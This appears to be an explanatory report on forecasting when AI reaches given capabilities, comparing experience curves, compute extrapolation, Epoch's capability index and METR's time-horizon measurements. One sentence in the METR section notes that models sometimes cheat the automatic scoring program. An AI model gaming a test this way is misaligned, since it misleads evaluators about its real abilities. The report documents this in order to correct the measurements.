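# How well experience curves forecast when AI reaches a given capability

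## Experience curves, compute extrapolation and the question between them

An experience curve shows how the cost of making something falls as its makers produce more of it. Engineers have drawn such curves since the 1930s, first for aircraft and later for ships, chemicals, semiconductors and solar panels, and planners have extended them to estimate future costs. Governments and AI companies now face the question of when AI will reach a given level of ability, and the same technique offers one way to estimate this. A forecaster can plot AI's past performance, extend the curve and read off the crossing date, the first date on which the measure reaches the threshold. In a rival technique, the forecaster ignores past performance, estimates how much computing power the ability requires, and projects when that much will be available.

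Forecast dates matter because preparing for advanced AI takes time. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organization RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) advise governments to plan for an early arrival of artificial general intelligence, which they define as systems able to do most economically valuable work at or above human level. They report that prediction markets and models built on computing trends center on the 2030s, while a 2023 survey of AI researchers gave a median of 2047 for a related milestone. They add that the field lacks forecasts whose outcomes are now known, so it is hard to check which method to trust. Older technologies have long records of known outcomes, which is the main reason to borrow methods from the people who study them.

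### Wright's aircraft and Moore's chips

Theodore Wright, director of engineering at the aircraft maker Curtiss-Wright, began studying in 1922 how the cost of an airplane varied with the number built, according to Colasuonno's *An Analysis of Progress Curve Conceptual Advances and Progress Curve Uses* (1967). In 1936 he published his finding that the average labor per airplane fell by about 20% each time the total number built doubled.

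Hogan (2020), in *An Analysis of Learning Curve Theory & Diminishing Rates of Learning*, works through an example that starts from a first airplane costing 100 hours of labor. After two airplanes the average is 80 hours. After four it is 64, and after eight about 51. These are averages over everything built so far, so the second airplane itself takes only 60 hours (two airplanes at 80 hours make 160, less the first 100). J. R. Crawford, working for Lockheed in the 1940s, applied the rule to each unit instead, which puts the second airplane at 80 hours. Later forecasting studies mostly follow Crawford and track the current cost of one unit. In either version the formula is

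cost = A · x^b

where A is the cost of the first unit, x is cumulative production (everything made up to that point) and b is a negative number that sets the speed of learning. For a 20% fall per doubling, b = log 0.8 / log 2, or about −0.32. This is Wright's law.

The 20% figure is not universal. Mishina, in *Learning by New Experiences*, studied the B-17 bomber at Boeing's main plant in Seattle, where labor per airframe dropped from 142,837 hours in September 1941 to 15,316 in August 1944. A standard fit gives a fall of 27.9% per doubling, though Mishina warns that the estimate is unreliable because the errors around the line are correlated from month to month. Wright had much less data. One of the 1936 series covered fewer than 150 airplanes and another fewer than 40. The only justification Mishina finds for the formula is that it was easy to compute and later fit well in other industries.

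Gordon Moore, then head of research at Fairchild Semiconductor, put time on the horizontal axis instead of production. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965), Moore estimated how many components a chip should hold to minimize the cost per component. That number was about 50 in 1965 and had been doubling roughly every year. Ten more doublings would give 51,200 in 1975. Moore projected 65,000, which is about what sixteen annual doublings give from a single transistor in 1959. He based the projection on a line through five data points, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*.

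Ten years later, in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, Moore (1975) found that complexity had doubled about every year, as forecast. Of the 65,000-fold growth since 1959, Moore attributed a factor of about 20 to larger chips, about 32 to finer lines, and the remaining factor of about 100 to cleverer design. Moore saw room for only another factor of four from design, and so slowed the forecast for the years ahead to a doubling every two years. Over a decade, that rate gives a 32-fold increase instead of 1,024-fold, so a forecaster who had kept extending the old line would have been wrong by a factor of 32.

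Both men's observations make straight lines on logarithmic scales, where equal distances stand for equal ratios and the step from 10 to 100 is as long as the step from 100 to 1,000. Wright's law needs this scale on both axes. Each doubling of production moves the next point the same distance to the right, each 20% cut moves it the same distance down, and the points therefore fall on a line with slope b:

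log(cost) = log A + b · log x

Moore's trend needs a logarithmic scale only on the vertical axis, because years add while components multiply.

Researchers have since extended Moore's observation into a generalized Moore's law, under which the cost or performance of any technology improves by a roughly fixed percentage each year. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) compared it with Wright's law and several other formulas on 62 technologies. Under Wright's law, progress depends on production and stops when production stops, whereas under the generalized Moore's law it depends on time and continues regardless.

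### A date from computing power

The rival method starts from training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that a developer uses to train a model. The unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation. Suppose that some ability requires a training run of 10^30 FLOP, that the largest run today uses 10^26, and that the largest run grows fourfold each year. The gap is a factor of 10,000. The time needed to close it is

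years = log(required / available) / log(yearly growth) = log 10,000 / log 4 ≈ 6.6

Counting from December 2026, the answer is the middle of 2033. This method, called naive compute extrapolation, extends a fixed trend in compute until it reaches a fixed estimate of the compute a capability needs. When the estimate comes from the human brain, as in Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors", the result is called a brain-compute forecast.

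Compute extrapolation is appealing partly because the forecast date is not very sensitive to errors in the estimated compute requirement. If compute grows fourfold a year, each factor of ten in the requirement moves the date by about 1.7 years, so a thousandfold error moves it by about five years, which is tolerable for some purposes. But the requirement is also the hardest input to check, since nobody can observe it until some system has the capability, and estimates could be wrong by many factors of ten.

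The growth rate looks more certain because it is a matter of record, but it depends on what the forecaster counts. Epoch AI (2026), a research group that tracks AI trends, finds that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Luke Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, finds that the world's total stock of AI computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Josh You, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, finds that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

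| What grows | Growth per year | Years to grow 10,000-fold |
|---|---|---|
| Largest training run (invented example) | 4× | 6.6 |
| Training compute of frontier language models (Epoch AI) | 5× | 5.7 |
| Total AI computing capacity (Emberson) | 3.3× | 7.7 |
| Computing power of chips sold per quarter (You) | 2.5× | 10.1 |

Only the fivefold figure describes training runs directly, so it suits a short projection best. Over ten years the slower rates matter more, because the compute used in a single run cannot grow faster than the world's supply of chips forever. Epoch AI observes that OpenAI and Anthropic have been adding compute faster than the world as a whole, and that this could stop once they hold a much larger share of the total. Longer training runs have also contributed to the growth. According to Epoch AI, training times have risen about 1.4-fold a year, but there are economic reasons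 not to train for more than about nine months, which frontier developers would reach around 2027. If training times stopped rising and nothing replaced that source of growth, the growth in training compute would drop from fivefold to about 3.6-fold a year. This slowdown may not happen, because developers might use more chips at once instead.

The starting point matters less. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Starting from that figure instead of 10^26 makes the invented date a little over a year earlier.

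The remaining claim is that the ability arrives when the compute does. The calculation estimates when developers could afford a training run of a certain size, but it doesn't measure ability. If the ability also depends on better data or on a training method that nobody has found, it will arrive later. Better algorithms would bring the date forward, because they let developers reach the same performance with fewer operations. Forecasters often account for this by using effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency from better algorithms. If efficiency doubled every year in the example above, effective compute would grow eightfold a year and the wait would shrink from 6.6 years to 4.4. The requirement must then also be stated in effective compute, as 10^30 FLOP *with today's algorithms*.

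A performance-curve forecaster can also use compute, by plotting ability against it instead of against time or production. This approach differs from compute extrapolation in how it links compute to ability. The performance-curve forecaster estimates the link from past models and can check within a year or two whether new models fall on the line. A forecaster who extrapolates compute instead assumes a single figure for how much compute the capability requires, and can watch compute grow exactly as predicted for a decade without learning whether that figure was right.

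### What it would mean to do better

"The middle of 2033" is a point forecast, a single value with no statement of how far off it may be. Almost every point forecast is wrong, and without an expected error we can't tell whether a miss of three years is bad luck or a sign that the method has failed. In *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) complain that people who use experience curves typically stop at a point forecast. They recommend a distributional forecast, which spreads probability over the possible outcomes. In the invented example, such a forecast might give a 10% chance of a crossing before 2031, 50% before mid-2033 and 90% before 2038.

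Using data ending in 2009, Nagy and colleagues projected that electricity from home solar systems would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020 (with an expected error range of 3 to 12 cents) and 2 cents in 2030 (0.4 to 11 cents). They compared this with about 5 cents for coal power. At the central estimate for 2030, solar is far cheaper than coal, but at the top of the range it costs more than twice as much, and an investor would want to know both. Even these ranges are not full distributions, because they show the typical size of the error without stating a probability.

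Researchers usually estimate expected errors by hindcasting, which means making forecasts as if from a past date. For example, a researcher might fit a law to transistor prices through 1980, use it to predict the price in 1985, and compare the prediction with the actual price. This gives one error at a lead time of five years, where lead time is the time between the forecast date and the date being predicted. Repeating this from every possible starting year and for dozens of technologies gives enough errors to show how they grow with lead time.

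In a hindcast, unlike a real forecast, the researcher already knows what happened and may unintentionally choose laws and technologies that fit it. Nagy and colleagues guarded against selective choice of technologies by including every one for which they could find at least ten years of unbroken data on cost and production. But products that failed early seldom leave ten years of data, so the sample probably leans towards technologies that kept improving.

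To beat another method, a forecasting method should make smaller errors when both predict the same event from the same date. It should also be calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the events to which it assigns an 80% chance should happen. Both tests are needed. A forecaster who gives every milestone an even chance of arriving within fifty years might be perfectly calibrated but useless, and a forecaster whose errors are small on average may still greatly underestimate the chance of a large one.

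Both tests have to use data that played no part in building the method, because a formula with enough adjustable parameters can closely fit any past data. Nagy and colleagues tried one formula, combining Wright's law with Moore's, that fitted the known data well but produced such large and erratic errors on later data that they dropped it from the comparison. Likewise, a compute requirement revised after the results are in doesn't count as a successful forecast.

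### From unit costs to levels of ability

Nearly all the evidence for performance curves concerns prices. Nagy and colleagues measured progress by the inflation-adjusted cost of one unit because cost allows comparison between very different products. They acknowledge that no single number captures a technology's performance, since a computer, for example, has a speed, a storage capacity and a size as well as a price. They kept only technologies whose unit served the same function throughout the period, but concede that a modern transistor may still differ a good deal from an early one.

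AI has a series of this kind. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than the price of any earlier transformative technology. That series is evidence about the future price of abilities that already exist. But most of the milestones that concern planners are abilities that nobody can yet buy at any price, and falling prices for existing abilities do not by themselves show when new ones will arrive.

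Forecasting when AI reaches a given capability requires a measure of ability, and such measures behave differently from prices. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many tests into one score. Epoch AI estimates that the highest score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174, above what the earlier trend implied. Doubling an index score has no clear meaning, whereas halving a price means the same thing for beer as for solar panels, so a law about fixed percentage changes may not make sense for such an index.

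Moore's component count is a partial precedent for forecasting capability, since it tracked what engineers could build and not only what it cost. But it is only one series, and Moore defined even that as the number of components per chip at which each component cost least. The typical forecast errors that researchers have measured for aluminum, beer and transistors therefore may not apply to AI, and a forecaster who wants to use them has to check them against AI's own record.

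## Choosing a measure of capability and fixing the threshold

The measure determines which milestones a forecast can cover. The cost records behind experience curves suggest four requirements for it. Each step on the scale should represent the same amount of progress. The record should be roughly straight on a logarithmic scale, because Wright's law and the generalized Moore's law both assume this. It should contain many dated points, since the forecaster estimates the typical error from the scatter around the line. And the scale should continue well past the threshold, so that models near the threshold still get different scores.

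A single benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks) can track progress only for a short time. Scores cannot pass 100%, and older models score near zero on a test hard enough to challenge next year's models.

A constant unit is even harder to find. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI ability has one. One more degree Celsius is the same amount of warming anywhere on the thermometer, but a small rise in a benchmark score may reflect a small improvement or a huge one. If Lewis is right, claims that AI is "improving exponentially" have no firm meaning. But forecasting when AI will reach a threshold doesn't require a constant unit of ability. The measure only has to keep moving at a steady rate between today's models and the threshold, and forecasters can at least partly check that against past data.

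### Prices and index points

The price of a fixed level of performance is the measure closest to the data that Nagy and colleagues used. A forecaster picks a benchmark score, finds the cheapest model that reaches it at each date, and records the cost of running the whole test. The price per word of output would be misleading, because a model with a lower price per word may need many more words to reach the same answer. Inflation-adjusted dollars are a constant unit, and a price has no upper limit. Stewart also reports that this price falls rapidly, so a trend shows up quickly.

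Forecasters can use such a series to predict when an existing ability will become affordable, but not when a new one will arrive. Suppose a model does a job for $1,000 that a person does for $100, and the model's price falls tenfold each year. The model will match the person's price in one year.

The Epoch Capabilities Index avoids the ceiling by combining many benchmarks. It rests on item-response theory, a set of statistical techniques familiar from school exams, which estimates the ability of every test taker and the difficulty of every question together from the record of who passed what. In its simplest form,

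log(p / (1 − p)) = ability − difficulty

where p is the chance of passing and p / (1 − p) is the odds. Models that have taken both an old benchmark and a new one tie the two together, so harder tests can join the scale as easier ones fill up.

Ability in this formula is already on a logarithmic scale, since each extra unit multiplies the odds of passing by the same factor. This partly solves the problem of applying percentage laws to an index. The forecaster should fit a straight line to the index points themselves. The index's recent gain of 14 points a year then corresponds to a fixed percentage change a year in prices.

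The drawback is that the points have no meaning outside the index. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) point out in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that the index lets Epoch AI merge many benchmarks but is harder to interpret. A forecaster can extend the line from Claude Fable 5.2's 174 points to 188 a year later, but nobody knows in advance what a model with 188 points will be able to do. Epoch AI also made a Bayesian revision to the index in November 2026, so anyone setting a threshold in points has to specify which version they are using.

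### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR, a research non-profit, measures AI ability by how long tasks take people. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is the time people typically take to do tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing. It measures the difficulty of the tasks, not the time the model takes. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, AI agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

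METR begins with a suite of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, each scored pass or fail by a program. Skilled contractors, with about five years of experience on average, are timed as they attempt the tasks. METR takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so one hour and four hours give two hours. Nguyen and Fithian report that METR had no usable human times for 29% of the tasks in the 2026 suite and used an expert's estimate instead.

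Each AI model then attempts every task several times. METR's staff look for runs in which the model cheated the scoring program and correct the marks. They next fit a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from near 100% success on the shortest tasks towards zero on the longest. In a March 2026 note on the method's uncertainties, METR gives a formula that is equivalent to

p / (1 − p) = (h / t)^β

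where t is the human time for the task, h is the model's 50% time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h the odds are even. The 80% horizon, at which the odds are four to one, is h × (1/4)^(1/β).

*tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) quotes METR's time horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. Those figures imply a β of about 0.8, and the resulting curve gives GPT-5 roughly a one-in-four chance of completing an eight-hour task. That chance is an average over very different tasks. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

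METR plots each model's horizon against its release date, with the horizon on a logarithmic scale. It does not use release dates to estimate the horizons, so the method does not force the points onto a straight line. For models released from 2019 to March 2025, METR found that an exponential trend fitted much better than a linear or hyperbolic one.

### Versions, readings and doubling times

METR has changed its task suite twice. It released version 1.0 with the original paper in March 2025 and version 1.1 in January 2026. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, version 1.1 raised the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. But METR (2026) described version 1.1 as nearly saturated in its progress report for February, and by May it was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment,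 Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's next set of results on November 20, 2026, using a new suite with much longer tasks and some that call for judgment.

| Suite | Doubling time reported | Growth per year | Time from a 40-hour to a 2,000-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (March 2025) | about 7 months | 3.3× | 3.3 years |
| 1.1 (January 2026), recent models | about 4 months | 8× | 1.9 years |
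| November 2026 | 3.6 months | 10× | 1.7 years |

The last column runs from a working week to a working year, which is 5.6 doublings. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes the original plot as showing a doubling every four months, but that rate applies only to models from about 2024 on. For the whole period since 2019, METR (2026) found a doubling time of 196 days with both version 1.0 and version 1.1. (METR calls this seven months, though it is closer to six and a half.) A forecaster therefore has to state both the suite and the years used to estimate a doubling time. Whether the trend has really changed is disputed.

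The readings have climbed from minutes to days. Nguyen and Fithian put GPT-4 at 4 minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) puts Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at about five hours at the start of 2026 and Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours a few weeks later. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that, on the November suite, recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The 3.6-month doubling time is from the same article.

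Going from GPT-5's reading to 40 hours takes 4.1 doublings, or 15 months at the latest rate. METR added GPT-5 to its chart in August 2025, 15 months before the November report, so the reported rate and levels roughly agree. The comparison is loose because the two readings come from different suites.

### Errors in the level and errors in the slope

Individual estimates are much less certain than the smooth chart suggests. For Claude Opus 4.6, Cotra gives a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. At one doubling every 3.6 months, going from the bottom of that range to the top would take 13 months. METR calculates such intervals by repeatedly resampling the task families, tasks and attempts with replacement, and refitting the curve each time. The intervals are widest for the strongest models because the suite has few tasks that those models fail. In version 1.1, no task was longer than 30 hours.

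METR's March note shows how much a model's measured time horizon depends on choices that look minor. Changing the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes lowered its 50% horizon from 12 hours to 9 but almost doubled its 80% horizon. The 50% horizon fell because a few odd failures on easy tasks had made the fitted curve too shallow, and a shallower curve reaches 50% later.

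| Source of uncertainty in version 1.1 (METR) | Effect on recent 50% horizons |
|---|---|
| Which tasks happen to be in the suite | Often a factor of 2 either way |
| Shape of the success curve | Up to 35% lower |
| Leaving out publicly available tasks | 40% lower for Opus 4.6, little change for most models |
| Errors in the human times | Perhaps 30% lower, with anything from 0% to 60% possible |

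METR also fixed a mistake that month by removing an extra term that had been flattening the fitted curves. The fix cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

The growth rate usually matters more than the level for predicting when AI will reach a threshold. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, redid the analysis treating the human task times as uncertain. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons themselves were less stable. Counting failed human attempts raised them by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

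A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, which shifts the crossing date by a little over four months at the latest rate. A 10% error in the doubling time adds or removes about two months on the way from a working week to a working year, and more for thresholds further off. Both errors are small compared with the choice between doubling times of 3.6 and 7 months, which moves the same date by a year and a half.

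The growth rate is stable because an error that stretches all human times by the same factor shifts every model equally and doesn't change the slope. An error that grows with task length would change it. ErnestScribbler names one such error that the public data can't rule out, which is that METR's harder tasks may have drawn stronger contractors. If so, long tasks would take a typical expert longer than METR recorded, and the trend would be steeper than its chart shows.

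METR's curve assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption on METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They replaced the straight-line relationship with a spline, a flexible curve made of smoothly joined pieces, and fitted one spline for all the models. They then repeatedly held back about a fifth of the task families and used each version to predict the results on those. The spline did better on all 12 of their scores.

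The curve relating a task's length to its difficulty for AI is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are about equally hard for AI. Elsewhere the curve is close to straight. A model therefore needs much less improvement to go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains and look the same on METR's chart.

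This undermines the time horizon as a literal measure of time more than it undermines the trend. Nguyen and Fithian plotted each model's estimated ability without converting it to minutes, and after rescaling, the points fell almost exactly on METR's original ones. The straight line on the chart may therefore be a good record of growing ability, with somewhat misleading labels on its axis. The greater worry for a forecast is the unmeasured part of the scale. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason in principle why tasks longer than 30 hours should follow the same line, and another flat or steep stretch could lie among them. The November suite includes longer tasks, but Faisal reports that its human times are mostly estimates.

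### Work that a program cannot mark

METR's main suite contains only tasks with clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR's contractors lack an employee's background knowledge, so it compares a two-hour task to two hours of work by a new hire. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, but at different levels. It also found that AI models succeeded less often on messier tasks.

The judgment tasks added in November show how much the choice of measure can matter. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff found none of the evaluations useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Faisal reports that Anthropic's Opus 5.5 was graded "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, whereas every model a year earlier had been clearly below it. But there are not yet enough judgment tasks to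 fit a growth rate.

Tests on office work support the same conclusion. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own staff. None of the models, including the two with the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) estimates the gap between benchmark results and real work, using figures that OpenAI and Google published about their internal work. At 80% reliability, the horizons Naam derived from METR's scale were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. If the gap stayed at a factor of 33, real work would trail the benchmark by five doublings, or about 18 months. Naam argues that the gap is widening, since OpenAI's internal horizon grew more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations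 implied. If so, the delay has no fixed length.

Naam's ratios are rough. Naam estimated the benchmark time horizons by converting index scores, the companies' tasks differ from METR's in more than messiness, and the June-to-October comparison covers only four months. Still, a factor of 33 is far larger than any of the statistical errors in METR's measure, so a forecaster who cares about real work should worry more about which tasks the suite contains than about how METR fits the curve.

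### From a vague milestone to a resolvable threshold

No one can score a forecast of "human-level AI" without first agreeing on what would count. Resolution criteria are the written rules that settle the matter, and they have to be in place before the outcome is known. Suppose the milestone is human-level software engineering. One possible version reads: *the release date of the first publicly available model to which METR gives a 50% time horizon of at least 167 hours (a working month) on its November 2026 suite.*

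Each part of that sentence closes off a possible quarrel:

- The suite needs naming because a new version can move the levels even when the models stay the same.
- The reliability level matters as much as the number of hours. GPT-5's 80% horizon was 5.5 times shorter than its 50% horizon. With the same ratio and a 3.6-month doubling time, a switch from 50% to 80% would delay the crossing by about nine months.
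- The release date is a better choice than the publication date, since METR's results can come well after a model's release.
- The criteria should also cover a missing reading. METR skips some models, and in May 2026 it had no figures for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5.
- If the interval around a reading is as wide as the one for Opus 4.6, a central estimate above the line is weak evidence of a crossing. A stricter rule could require the lower end of the interval to clear it.

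"AI automates AI research" is harder to define, as Anthropic's attempt shows. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes the two-part threshold in the company's safety policy. It requires that Anthropic observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and that the cause plausibly be AI's own work rather than, for example, more computing power. This is much better than the slogan because it includes a number, a baseline and a condition about causes.

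The threshold of 2 still did not produce an agreed answer. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR found capabilities advancing at about twice their earlier rate, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3. The threshold is in the middle of that range. Cotra concluded that Anthropic had already crossed it, while Anthropic had written only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Outsiders can't easily settle the question. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. A forecaster who wants a clear result should choose a measurement that someone will publish, and say whether the central estimate is enough to count as crossing the threshold.

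A controlled trial would be easier to check. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), Bravansky and Mahamud gave researchers eight hours to make a training script run faster, randomly assigning each to one of two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The figure is clear, and anyone with the same task can repeat the trial. But it compares two models with each other on a single, already chosen task, and choosing what to work on is a large part of research.

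The same trade-off appears whenever a forecaster replaces a broad milestone with a narrow one. The thresholds in this table are invented examples:

| Vague milestone | Resolvable threshold | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Human-level software engineering | A 50% time horizon of 167 hours on METR's November 2026 suite | Judgment, knowledge of an employer's systems, and reliability above 50% |
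| AI automates AI research | A threefold speed-up over Opus 4.6 in a randomized trial on ten fixed tasks | Choosing research questions, and the pace of the field as a whole |
| AI is cheaper than human labor | Reaching a stated score on a named test costs less than a contractor's fee for the same work | Abilities that no model has yet |

One remedy is to forecast two thresholds for the same milestone. The first can use a measure with a long record, such as the 50% time horizon. The second can use a stricter test of what people care about, such as whether METR's staff would use an evaluation that a model designed. Only the first has enough data for a fitted trend and a known typical error. The forecaster has to make a separate estimate, with a wide range, of the delay between the two. Naam's comparison suggests that this delay could be a year and a half or more.

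## Choosing what drives the curve: time, production or compute

After choosing a measure and a threshold, a forecaster has to choose what drives the curve. The generalized Moore's law uses time, while Wright's law uses cumulative production, for which AI has several possible equivalents, including computing power. The choice hardly affects the forecast while production grows steadily, but it can shift the predicted date of reaching the threshold by years if investment speeds up or slows down.

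### The two laws as yearly changes

The laws are easiest to compare as equations for the yearly change in cost. With natural logarithms throughout, the generalized Moore's law is

change in log cost = μ + noise

and Wright's law is

change in log cost = ω × (change in log cumulative production) + noise

The drift μ is the average yearly change, and ω is the exponent b from Wright's original formula. Small values are close to percentages, so a μ of −0.05 means cost falls by about 5% a year.

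Lafond and colleagues use this form, which models yearly changes, whereas Nagy and colleagues fitted a line to the logarithms of the costs. A line through the costs implies that a spike in cost will fade and that cost will return to the line. With yearly changes, the spike carries over into every later year, and the forecast starts from the latest known cost. Lafond and colleagues think it more reasonable to link progress to the growth of experience than to its level. They also found that for about half of their technologies, fitting the levels risked finding a relationship that wasn't there.

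In 1979 Sahal pointed out that the two laws can amount to the same thing. Suppose that the logarithm of cumulative production rises by the same amount, r, every year. Wright's law then becomes

change in log cost = ω × r + noise

which is the generalized Moore's law with a drift of μ = ω × r. Dividing by r gives Sahal's identity:

ω = μ / r

As long as growth is this steady, data that fit one law will fit the other equally well, so more data of the same kind can't show which is right.

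The identity holds closely for solar panels. Lafond and colleagues use 41 years of data to estimate μ at −0.121, so the price fell by about 11% a year. Cumulative production grew at r = 0.318, or about 37% a year. The identity gives ω = −0.121 / 0.318 = −0.381. The direct estimate is −0.380, which means the price fell by 23% with each doubling of cumulative production.

Now suppose that r halves to 0.159, or about 17% a year. A forecaster who uses time still expects a yearly change of −0.121. One who uses production expects −0.380 × 0.159 = −0.060. For a panel that costs $1.00 today, they would predict these prices:

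| Forecast | After 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalized Moore's law | 55¢ | 30¢ | 9¢ |
| Wright's law, r stays at 0.318 | 55¢ | 30¢ | 9¢ |
| Wright's law, r halves to 0.159 | 74¢ | 55¢ | 30¢ |

An experience curve shows how much investment a new technology needs to become competitive, as Yuri Ermoliev explains in the foreword to Stephan Alberth's *Forecasting technology costs via the Learning Curve* (2007). When that happens depends on how quickly people deploy the technology, so Wright's law alone doesn't give a date. Under the law, halving the growth rate of cumulative production doubles the wait for any price threshold.

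### Which law forecast better

Nagy and colleagues compared six formulas on their 62 technologies, which had between 10 and 39 years of annual data each:

| Law | What log cost depends on | Idea behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Generalized Moore | Time | Progress comes whatever the level of production |
| Wright | Log of cumulative production | Makers learn by producing |
| Lagged Wright | Log of cumulative production up to the previous year | Learning takes a year to show |
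| Goddard | Log of the current year's production | Producing on a large scale is cheaper |
| Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen | Logs of the current year's production and of all earlier production | Both scale and learning matter |
| Nordhaus | Time and the log of cumulative production | Learning adds to progress from outside |

For each hindcast, they fitted each formula by least squares to all the data before the starting date. They measured each error as the difference between the logarithms of the actual and predicted costs. They dropped Nordhaus's formula for overfitting, which left 37,745 errors from the other five to analyze.

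Wright's law produced the best forecasts, followed closely by the generalized Moore's law. Goddard's formula was the worst at short lead times. The formula of Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen was the worst at long ones, probably because its extra parameter let it fit noise in the past data. The generalized Moore's law fell somewhat further behind Wright's law at long lead times, but the difference between them was only borderline statistically significant.

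Nagy and colleagues found that the square root of the forecast error (in base-10 logarithms) started at 0.16 to 0.19 and rose by 0.024 to 0.028 with each year of lead time, depending on the law. At the middle of those ranges, a typical forecast is wrong by a factor of about 1.2 after five years, 1.5 after ten and 3 after twenty. Errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between laws, so a forecaster gains more from knowing how erratic a technology has been than from picking the best law. Beer, sodium, refined cane sugar and aluminum were among the easiest to predict.

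Lafond and colleagues repeated the comparison on 51 technologies, most from the same database. They estimated each law from six years of data at a time and adjusted the errors for each technology's volatility, so that the most erratic technologies would not dominate the result. Forecasts from time and forecasts from production usually missed in the same direction and by similar amounts. Those from production (Wright's law) did slightly better, mainly at the longest lead times, where there were few forecasts to compare.

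Even that slight edge for Wright's law is probably overstated, because Lafond and colleagues used actual future production in its hindcasts. Someone forecasting in 1990 could not have known how many solar panels the world would make by 2000, and an error in that production forecast would have added to the error in the price forecast. According to Alberth, past projections for solar power went wrong partly in this way, because forecasters assumed that recent growth, sometimes as high as 50% a year, would continue.

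### Why steady growth hides the difference

Wright's law could predict costs clearly better than a time trend only if cumulative production had risen unevenly. It seldom does, because one unusual year barely changes a running total. If a product's makers have produced 1,000 units and would normally make another 100 this year, making only 50 brings the total to 1,050 instead of 1,100. If cost falls 20% with each doubling of cumulative production, this shortfall raises the predicted cost by just 1.5%. The price of primary aluminum typically strays about 8% from its trend in a single year, which would hide an effect of that size.

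Lafond and colleagues derived an approximate formula for this smoothing:

variance of growth in cumulative production ≈ variance of growth in production × tanh(g / 2)

Here g is the average growth rate of production, and the tanh (hyperbolic tangent) term is close to g / 2 when growth is slow. For primary aluminum, g is 0.088, so by the formula the yearly growth of cumulative production has about 4% of the variance of the yearly growth of production. The measured figure is about 2%, because the standard deviation of yearly growth is 0.256 for production and 0.040 for cumulative production.

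Steady growth also makes it risky to read ω as a speed of learning. For isopropyl alcohol, Lafond and colleagues estimate ω at −1.68, which would mean that cost falls by 69% with each doubling of cumulative production. But their data cover only nine years, during which cumulative production grew by about 2% a year. At that rate a doubling takes 30 years, so the data don't include one. The exponent is large only because it is the ratio of an ordinary fall in cost, about 4% a year, to a very small growth rate.

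### Does production cause costs to fall?

Researchers disagree about what drives the curve. Alberth's evidence favors cumulative production. His 2007 paper tested experience curves on 12 technologies and measured how far ahead each forecast looked in doublings of cumulative production. Forecasts one doubling ahead, usually two to six years, showed no overall tendency to be too high or too low. Six doublings ahead, the average error was about 5%, but only four technologies had enough data, and overestimates and underestimates cancel out in that average. Alberth's 2008 article added a comparison with a time trend and, according to Lafond and colleagues, found the experience curve "vastly superior".

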